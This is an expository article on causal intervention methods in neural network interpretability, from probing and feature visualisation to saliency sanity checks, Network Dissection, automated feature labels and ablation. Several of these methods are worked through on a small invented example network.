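# Causal mediation and intervention analysis in neural networks, from GAN dissection to activation patching

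## Networks, units and what it means to intervene

Causal mediation and intervention analysis is a group of methods for finding which internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. A researcher changes the value of a part while the network runs, lets the rest of the computation continue from the new value, and measures how the output changes. In image generators, GAN dissection forces parts of the network on or off. In language models, causal mediation analysis splits an effect into direct and indirect components, and activation patching copies internal values from one run into another.

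### Layers, units and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand possible labels. In between, the calculation goes through layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones. The simplest kind of layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero, so that a neuron with two inputs computes

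h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b a little at a time until the network does well on a large set of examples. After that, they stay fixed. The value h, the neuron's *activation*, depends on the input. An *intervention*, in the sense used here, replaces an activation without changing the weights, so it lasts for a single run.

Many image networks use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across the image and computes one number at each position, using the same weights everywhere. The resulting grid of numbers, called a feature map, shows where the filter's pattern appears in the image. A layer has many filters and therefore many feature maps, also called channels. The activation of a channel is a whole grid, so a layer with 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid holds 32,768 numbers. A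 researcher can change a channel everywhere or only in one region, such as the top left corner. From here on, a *unit* is one neuron or one channel, and a *component* is any part a researcher studies, from a single unit to a whole layer.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, uses layers like these to make pictures. It consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator takes a random vector, which is a list of random numbers, and computes an image from it, typically starting with a coarse grid and working up to full resolution. The discriminator takes an image and estimates whether it is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real photographs. After training, only the generator is needed to make pictures. A different random vector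 gives a different picture, and the same vector always gives the same picture as long as the generator adds no further noise. In the basic design, nobody labels the objects in the pictures, so if some channels turn out to correspond to windows, that correspondence developed during training without being specified.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model of the usual kind computes a probability for every token that might come next. It keeps one vector for each token position and updates that vector layer by layer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update at layer l as

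z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z is the vector at one position, a is what the attention layer adds and m is what the MLP layer adds. Attention is how information gets from one position to another. An attention layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to put on each earlier position and brings over a mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. From the last z the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and converts these scores into probabilities.

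Researchers call the running sum z the residual stream. Whatever a head adds to the stream stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, so a head can influence the output by many routes. Information can also remain in the stream unused, which means purely observational methods can detect it there without showing that the network uses it.

### Tracking a concept without using it

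A unit's activation may be high whenever the picture contains a tree, or whenever the subject of the sentence is plural, even if the network doesn't use that unit to process trees or plurals. Researchers usually collect this kind of evidence on a large scale by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. If the probe does well, the property can be recovered from the activations. But the probe is not part of the network, and the network itself may not use the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method.

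The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. One hidden unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds the total i + j + k. The output copies the third unit and multiplies the other two by zero, so the network adds all three digits in one step. A probe still recovers i + j and k without error, and someone who suspected that the network first adds i to j and then adds k would wrongly take this as confirmation.

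Geiger and colleagues chose those weights by hand, but Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something close to it in a trained network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, to count between one and ten black shapes. The network also has a CLS token, which gathers information from the patches and is used to produce the answer. In the final layers, a probe on the patches that contain shapes recovers the count with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced the activations of these patches with activations from an image with a different count, the prediction did not change. Their explanation, which they call preliminary, is that attention no longer carries information from the patches into CLS in these layers.

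The opposite mismatch appeared in the middle layers, where the probe recovered the count only weakly from the patches with shapes, yet replacing a single patch could flip the prediction from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Probe accuracy was therefore a misleading measure of importance at both depths. Huang and Chang studied one network on a toy task and ran the replacements on 20 pairs of images, so we don't yet know how common such mismatches are.

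*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed information that a probe had identified in language models and then measured the models' behaviour. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the information is for the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people then categorise it.

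A network can carry information that it does not use. Some of this information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, and it could easily accumulate in the residual stream. Some of it comes from correlations in the training data. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a unit that responds to grass will also predict cows fairly well, whether or not later layers use that unit to identify cows.

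### The do-operator

Statisticians know an older version of this problem. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates it with a disease and its symptom. However much data a doctor has on how often the two occur together, the data alone cannot settle whether treating the symptom would cure the disease. Write x for the severity of the disease and y for the severity of the symptom, with

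x = u
y = βx + v,

where u and v stand for everything else that has an influence, and β for how strongly the disease brings on the symptom. As a piece of algebra, the equation for y can just as well be solved for x, and then it looks as if the symptom produced the disease. Pearl avoids this by treating each equation as a one-way assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse.

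The intervention do(X = x₀) replaces the equation for X with X = x₀ and leaves every other equation unchanged. Giving a drug that suppresses the symptom completely corresponds to do(Y = 0). The equation for x is still x = u, so the patient is as ill as before. A cure corresponds to do(X = 0), and the symptom drops to v. By contrast, a doctor who merely observes that y is 0 has good reason to think that the disease is mild or absent, because the two go together in the undisturbed system. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the operation as surgery on the model. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the intervention removes all the arrows that point into X and keeps the ones that lead out.

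### A network as a causal graph

In medicine somebody has to supply the equations, and Pearl insists that behind every causal conclusion there is some causal assumption which observational data cannot test. For a neural network the equations are already there, because they are the program. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network with two hidden layers as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂).

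These are the kind of assignments that Pearl's method requires, with no unknown influences like u and v. To carry out do(H₂ = h), a researcher runs the network up to H₂, replaces the result with h, and lets f₃ compute the output from h. Overwriting a single neuron in H₂ is the same operation applied to one number in the list. In general, do(A = a) means setting component A to the value a.

McGrath and colleagues sum this up as "the compute graph is the causal graph". The claim is only about how the network's own activations depend on each other. They say they do not mean that networks build causal models of the world or learn to reason about causes.

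The complete graph of a large model contains billions of operations, so it is of little use as an explanation. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) describe the main challenge as finding a much smaller graph that explains how the model performs a specific behaviour. The definition of do also lets the researcher choose the value a, and Mueller and colleagues note that this choice significantly affects which components appear influential.

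### Running the same case twice

Even with an agreed definition of an intervention, we cannot observe its effect on a particular person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on an individual as Yₜ − Y꜀, the individual's outcome under the treatment minus their outcome under the control condition. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, which Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference". In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce gets the standard treatment and lives for another four years. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but nobody who follows her case can find that out.

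He saw two ways around it, both resting on assumptions that no one can test. A scientist may assume that the case stays the same between trials. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off, for example, assumes that the lamp was not about to go on by itself. A statistician may instead treat some people and not others, then compare the averages of the two groups. This gives the average causal effect for the population but leaves the effect on Joyce unknown.

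A network is like the light switch, except that its stability is a property of the program and does not have to be assumed. The same weights, input and intervention always give the same output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that Holland's problem therefore does not arise, because a researcher can run a sentence through a language model with and without any intervention and subtract one output from the other. A language model may pick its next word at random, but the input determines the probabilities, which researchers can measure directly. With a GAN, they save the random vector and reuse it.

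What does survive is the ordinary problem of sampling. The effect on one sentence is exact, but a claim about sentences in general is a claim about an average, and the researcher has only tried some of them. Take a score between 0 and 1 and a number of independent runs n decided in advance. One bound that Asiaee gives then guarantees a margin of error ε, except with probability δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

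For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk of falling outside it, that comes to 738 runs, which would be a sizeable trial in medicine but takes only moments on a small network.

### The example network

It helps to have one network so small that every method can be worked through on it with pencil and paper. The following one is invented for that purpose. Its input x is either 0 or 1. It has three units, A, B and C, and each of them copies the input:

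A = x, B = x, C = x.

The output is

y = A + 2B + 3AB.

Left to run normally, the network can only be in two states.

| x | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

All three units track both x and y perfectly, so neither probing the network nor watching it run could tell them apart. But only A and B can affect the output, because C does not appear in the formula for y and nothing else in the network uses it. C is like the unused units in the adding network of Geiger and colleagues.

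The term 3AB adds an interaction between A and B. It contributes only when both are on, as happens in real networks when one part matters only in the presence of another. How much changing A affects the output therefore depends on the value of B.

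## What pictures of units show

A picture of a unit shows the kind of input that strongly activates it. Researchers find such inputs in a collection of photographs or compute them from scratch. A related method, the saliency map, marks the pixels of one image that most affect an output. None of these methods replaces an activation inside the network, so they show how the input affects a unit or the output, but not what the unit contributes to the output.

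### The inputs that activate a unit most

The simplest way to picture what a unit responds to is to run thousands of images through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the images that activate it most. For a channel, the researcher finds the highest activation in its grid and crops the patch of the image that feeds into that position. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this for a network they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes, and showed the nine strongest activations for each channel.

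The nine patches for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common. For such cases, Zeiler and Fergus used a second step, a "deconvnet" that runs the layers backwards. It keeps one chosen activation, sets all others in the layer to zero, and works back to the pixels. Where the network had kept only the largest number in a small region, the deconvnet puts the value back at the position it came from. It then sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse. The resulting image showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. The method also showed channels responding to corners in layer 2, mesh patterns in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in layer 5.

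To check the pictures, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and measured the channel's activity at each position. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that the picture had shown. They also recorded the classifier's output and found that the most active channel did not always respond to the part of the photograph that the classifier relied on. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in layer 5 responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the most active channel responded to people's faces, but the classifier was sensitive to the dog.

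### Synthesising an input

Things occur together in photographs, so a unit's top-ranked images may not show which thing it responds to. If every one of these images shows a dog's face, the unit may respond to the face or only to the eyes. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) recommend computing an image instead, because this can separate what causes the activation from what accompanies the cause.

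The computation starts from random noise. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x. The gradient ∂a/∂x gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation rises as that pixel gets brighter. Each step moves the image a little in that direction,

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size. The weights stay fixed and the image changes, the reverse of what happens in training. For a channel, a(x) combines the activations over its whole grid.

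Without constraints, this produces images full of fine-grained noise that activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable. Every practical version therefore adds regularisation, a constraint that pushes the image towards something more natural. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made early pictures of whole classes by maximising the class score minus a penalty on the size of the pixel values. Other researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Olah and colleagues shift, scale and rotate the image slightly before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The most realistic pictures come from a learned prior, such as a GAN that generates the image, but it is then hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the GAN. In general, stronger regularisation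 brings back more of the correlations in real photographs that synthesis was supposed to remove.

A single synthetic image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues generated an image for one unit that showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The photographs that activated the unit supported this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

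### Saliency maps

A saliency map concerns a single image and a single output. Simonyan and colleagues explain it through a linear classifier, whose score for a class is

S(I) = w·I + b,

where I is the list of pixel values. Here the size of a pixel's weight in w measures its importance. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear formula approximates it, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀. One backward pass through the network computes w for all pixels. The map shows the absolute value at each pixel, so bright pixels are the ones where the smallest change would move the score most.

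The approximation holds only near I₀. Suppose x in the example network could take any value between 0 and 1. With A and B both equal to x, the output is y = 3x + 3x², and the gradient is 3 + 6x. The saliency is therefore 3 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1, although going from 0 to 1 changes the output by 6. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient between 0 and 1, which gives 6. Neither version distinguishes A, B and C, because a saliency map has entries only for the inputs, not for the units between them and the output.

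Many variants followed, and researchers often judged them by how convincing they looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that do not depend on appearance. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining anything the network has learned. The second trains a network with the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

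The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps did not change however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the values stopped agreeing with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A viewer could mistake the map of a randomised network for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which has no training, produces similar pictures.

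This is relevant to the deconvnet too, because it treats negative values much as guided backpropagation does. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues suggesting that both methods partly reconstruct the input. Some of the crisp detail in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures may therefore come from the input photographs. Researchers still use the randomisation test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its saliency maps change considerably under it. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead about what they do.

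### Network Dissection

A person has to look at all these pictures and decide what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a set of images called Broden, in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method treats each unit as a detector for one concept and measures how well the pixels it marks match the labelled ones.

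For a unit k, the method first collects its activations at every position in every image and finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed. The unit's feature map is much coarser than the image, so the method enlarges it to full size by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the unit's mask M. If L is the set of pixels with the label c, the score is the intersection over union,

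IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

with both sums running over the images before the division. Take three invented images and the label "tree":

| Image | Tree pixels | Pixels in the unit's mask | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 12 | 38 |

The IoU is 12/38, or about 0.32. The third image has no trees, but it still counts against the unit if it has labels for other objects.

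Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept when its IoU exceeds 0.04. The threshold T keeps the mask small, which limits the IoU a unit can reach on a large object. If trees cover 10% of the pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, a unit whose mask lies entirely on trees has an IoU of only 0.5/10 = 0.05. A low IoU can therefore mean that the unit reliably marks a small part of a large object.

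"Network Dissection" checked its labels by showing people 15 image patches for each unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden, the dataset that supplied them, has few words for simple patterns. A label can also be narrower than what the unit responds to. For example, the method chose "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

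Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of that last layer, so that each new channel was a random combination of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. But a rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the rotated network can give exactly the same output on every image. The number of detectors can therefore change greatly without any change in the network's behaviour. They concluded that interpretability is a separate property from how well a network discriminates between classes.

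In the example network, unit C shows the same gap between response and effect. Let x = 1 mean that a pixel belongs to a tree. A, B and C are then on exactly where there are trees, so each has an IoU of 1. Their top-activating inputs are identical, and so are the inputs that gradient ascent would find. Yet C has no effect on y. Ablation of class-selective units and GAN dissection both test how well a unit's response predicts its effect in real networks.

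### Predicting a unit from its picture

If synthetic pictures isolate the cause of a unit's activation, someone who has seen them should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed from an image. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 online participants, using the network and visualisation method of Olah and colleagues.

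Each participant saw nine reference pictures for a unit, then two copies of a photograph that activates it strongly, each with a square patch covering a different place. The experimenters had put one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. The participant had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. People who saw no reference pictures chose correctly 60% of the time (±3 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Those who saw synthetic pictures chose correctly 67% of the time (±4 points). With photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot, the results were between 66% and 67%.

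So pictures helped, but synthetic ones showed no advantage over ordinary photographs. Even the 7 points look modest, since always choosing the copy where the main object is still visible was right 63% of the time and needs no pictures. Two of the researchers who designed the task took it themselves and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, a large square patch often covers both a dog's eye and much of the face around it, and synthetic pictures are supposed to help people tell those apart. The experiment may have missed an advantage that a finer intervention would show.

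A different problem in some earlier experiments was that people could apparently choose correctly by elimination. The experiments showed people images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new images activated it more. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this task but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by ruling out whatever resembled the weakly activating images. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two networks. Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment is less exposed to this problem because it showed no weakly activating images and measured its own baseline.

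In their new version, Colin and colleagues ask people to click where they expect a feature to be active in an unfamiliar image, or to describe the feature in words. They tested six vision transformers with 377 participants, using features from sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into more specific directions than single units. On a scale where chance is 50, people scored 86 on a network trained with labels and 71 on DINOv2, a newer network trained without them. Of the six networks, DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, but people felt most confident in their descriptions of its features, which suggests that feeling you understand a feature is poor evidence that you do.

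### Changing the picture and keeping the behaviour

Zimmermann and colleagues tested what people can learn from pictures of ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose pictures do not reflect how the networks behave.

Their "fooling circuit" exploits the fact that a synthetic image looks nothing like a photograph at any stage of its construction. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and combined the three in a new unit A. With k a large constant, the wiring amounts to

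B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C.

(These letters come from their paper and don't refer to the example network.) On a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F, the feather unit. During gradient ascent, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but its picture shows a donut. They used this method to scramble the pictures for the entire last layer of a classifier, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture show the *Mona Lisa*.

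A second construction needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually drive units to much higher activations than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added "silent units" that stay at zero on the training set and switch on only when activations exceed the range seen there. The pictures of all 512 units in one layer of another network then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

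Nobody expects such circuits in a network that no one has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of the same problem in a standard classifier. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's synthetic picture with those produced by photographs of the class. On their scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthetic pictures stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity increased only after that. In most layers, the synthetic picture of a cat therefore resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of pizza do. This means the network mostly processes the synthetic picture differently from photographs of cats, even though it gives the picture a high cat score.

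Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. A synthetic picture approximates the input at which a function reaches its maximum. Consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that never decrease, each with the value 0 at the left end and 1 at the right. If one rises steeply at the start and the other only just before the end, the first is close to 1 in the middle and the second is close to 0. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess ½ for the value there. The same limit holds for neural networks in general, and maxima and minima determine a function only under very strong assumptions, for example that it is a straight line in one variable. This is a worst-case result, and training does not select functions to be misleading, so whether pictures are useful for real units has to be tested by experiment.

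### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation a useful tool, and recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. Exploration matters because a researcher has to choose a component, a value to give it and an output to measure before intervening. Someone looking at a layer of 512 channels for the first time has no basis for these choices, and a picture supplies one without first needing a hypothesis. Researchers probably would not have thought to test a classifier's fifth layer for a grass channel before Zeiler and Fergus had seen one.

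Pictures have also led to measurable improvements. Zeiler and Fergus looked at the first two layers of the leading classifier of the time and saw that the filters captured almost no medium-sized patterns, and that moving the filters across the image in large steps caused artefacts. Classification improved when the researchers made the filters smaller and halved the step from 4 pixels to 2. Pictures can also help researchers decide what to measure. Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a researcher who switches it off knows to test how well the network recognises cars as well as cats.

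Network Dissection provides a score but is less open-ended, since it can only find concepts on a predefined list.

Recent work tends to use pictures alongside other evidence. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and sets each synthetic picture next to dataset examples and images made with the feature turned up. Its evaluation is purely qualitative, on the grounds that no accepted measure of human interpretability exists yet. Other papers use raters. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students rated whether each feature was interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models described sets of synthetic pictures for 100 features without knowing which method had made each set. Such ratings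 measure whether a set of pictures has a clear common theme, but Colin and colleagues' result on confidence suggests that a clear theme may still be the wrong one.

### Automatic labels

A large language model has far too many features for people to inspect one by one. The usual solution is to collect the texts that activate a feature most and have another language model briefly describe what they share. This is the method of top-activating examples with a language model in place of the human reader, and it has the same weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Input-based explanations describe how a unit's activation depends on the input, and output-based explanations describe how the output changes with the unit's activation. Its framework scores only input-based explanations, which the paper calls perhaps its most significant limitation.

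Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured both. To test a description against the input, they had a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, then checked whether the first five activated it more strongly on average. To test it against the output, they turned the feature up while the model continued phrases such as "I think". A second model then had to use the description to pick out the resulting texts from those of two other randomly chosen features.

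Labels from top-activating texts did better on the input test than labels based on the words that a feature makes more likely. On the output test they did worse, often much worse (by up to 15 to 30%). This is partly because each test resembles the way one kind of label was made. The two kinds can also describe quite different things. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and turning it up made the model write about war. Together, these results suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which the top-activating texts alone would not have revealed. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

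One of the output-based methods multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to compute token scores, then takes the highest-scoring words. It beat the top-activating texts on the output test without changing any activations. Looking at the output side therefore helps on its own, but intervention is needed to check that the predicted effect occurs.

Other recent work has moved towards such checks. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) ranks tests of a feature's effect on the output as the most rigorous. *FADE* (2025) scores labels separately for faithfulness, because a label fitted to high activations may score poorly on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses descriptions that are tested by trying to reconstruct the activation from them. Several descriptions can pass that test while making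 different claims about what the activation does, and changing the activation would distinguish between them.

The same check works for attribution scores, which estimate how much each feature matters without intervening. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets individual sparse autoencoder features to zero, or adds to them, and measures the change in the language model's behaviour. It compares each edited run with one that passes through the autoencoder unedited. The autoencoder alters activations slightly even without an edit, and without this baseline some of that error would count as the feature's effect.

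## Switching units off

Ablation is an intervention that removes the information a component carries, to test whether the network uses that information. The researcher measures performance on a set of inputs, for example by accuracy or loss (the error score that training minimises). The effect is the result with the ablation minus the result without it.

### The replacement value

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with another value, since the next layer still requires an input from it. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

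In the example network, y = A + 2B + 3AB, which is 6 when x = 1. Setting A to zero lowers y to 2. If x is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, A has a mean of 0.5, and setting A to its mean gives y = 0.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 4. Replacing A with its value on another, randomly chosen input sets it to 0 or 1, so y is 2 or 6, and 4 on average. Setting C to any value leaves y at 6. Ablation therefore distinguishes C from A and B, which no probe or picture could do.

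The effect of removing A is −4 or −2, depending on the replacement. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) attribute such differences to two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the component would have passed to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which later layers may process as information about a different input, or which may conflict with the information in other components. Without intervention, the example network never has A at 0 and B at 1, so part of the fall to 2 is due to spoofing.

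Li and Janson's remedy is to use the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X; do(A = a)), M(X) ) ].

Here M(X) is the network's normal output on a random input X, the other term is its output with A set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. In the example network, setting A to a changes the output from 0 to a at x = 0, and from 6 to 2 + 4a at x = 1. If L is the squared difference, the average error is ½[a² + 16(1 − a)²], which is smallest at a = 16/17.

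| Replacement for A | y at x = 0 | y at x = 1 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 1 | 2 or 6 | 4.25 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 4 | 2.125 |
| Best constant (16/17) | 0.94 | 5.76 | 0.47 |

No other replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected error than the best constant. The expected error of a random replacement is an average over the constants it might draw, which can't be lower than the smallest error among them. Any error above that minimum must therefore come from spoofing. The minimum can still include some spoofing, since A may have no value that is neutral for later layers.

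Real networks have no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate examples no longer improves. Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the older methods was typically spoofing.

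Optimal ablation minimises an average over many inputs, so it can still make a component look almost irrelevant on a single input. At x = 1, for example, y falls only from 6 to 5.76. The choice of inputs matters even more. If every input had x = 1, the mean, the random draw and the best constant would all be 1, and none of these three ablations would change y. Only zero ablation would still show that the output depends on A.

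### Class selectivity and importance

Much of the work with pictures of units concentrates on units that respond strongly to one kind of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether such units matter more to the network than others. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

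They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the loss on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels again did no more damage than removing others.

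Morcos and colleagues had further reason to doubt that selectivity helps, because batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations and usually improves performance on new images, made channels less selective. They suggested that highly selective units might be harmful, and that studying such units, or synthesising the inputs that activate them most, could be misleading. They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, so the result might not extend to units that respond to a feature such as fur or wheels.

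They chose zero as the replacement because the mean did more damage in their CIFAR-10 networks. In GPT-2 small, zero did more damage than the mean. A likely reason for the difference is that the units in the image networks output max(0, ·) and so are at zero on many images, which makes zero a fairly ordinary value for them.

### Damage to individual classes

Overall accuracy averages over all classes, so it can hide a large effect on one of them. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class out of 365 by 23 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 0.06 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore repeated the ablations and recorded accuracy for each class. They used the classifier designs AlexNet and ResNet18, each trained separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection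 of photographs in 365 scene classes.

Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

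Among results for 365 classes, the worst will tend to look bad even if an ablation only reshuffles the errors at random. A control by Zhou and colleagues helps rule this out. They rotated the layer's channels into random combinations, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and ablated those instead. The greatest damage to any class was smaller than with the original units, so the concentration of damage is a property of the units themselves.

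Selectivity did predict importance when damage was measured this way. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units did less harm to overall accuracy, but found that the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class it hurt most. They also trained a simple model to predict that class from the unit's responses alone. On networks not used in its training, the model was right for 38 to 39% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. A unit's responses are therefore good evidence of what it does in these classifiers, though the predicted class was still wrong for most units.

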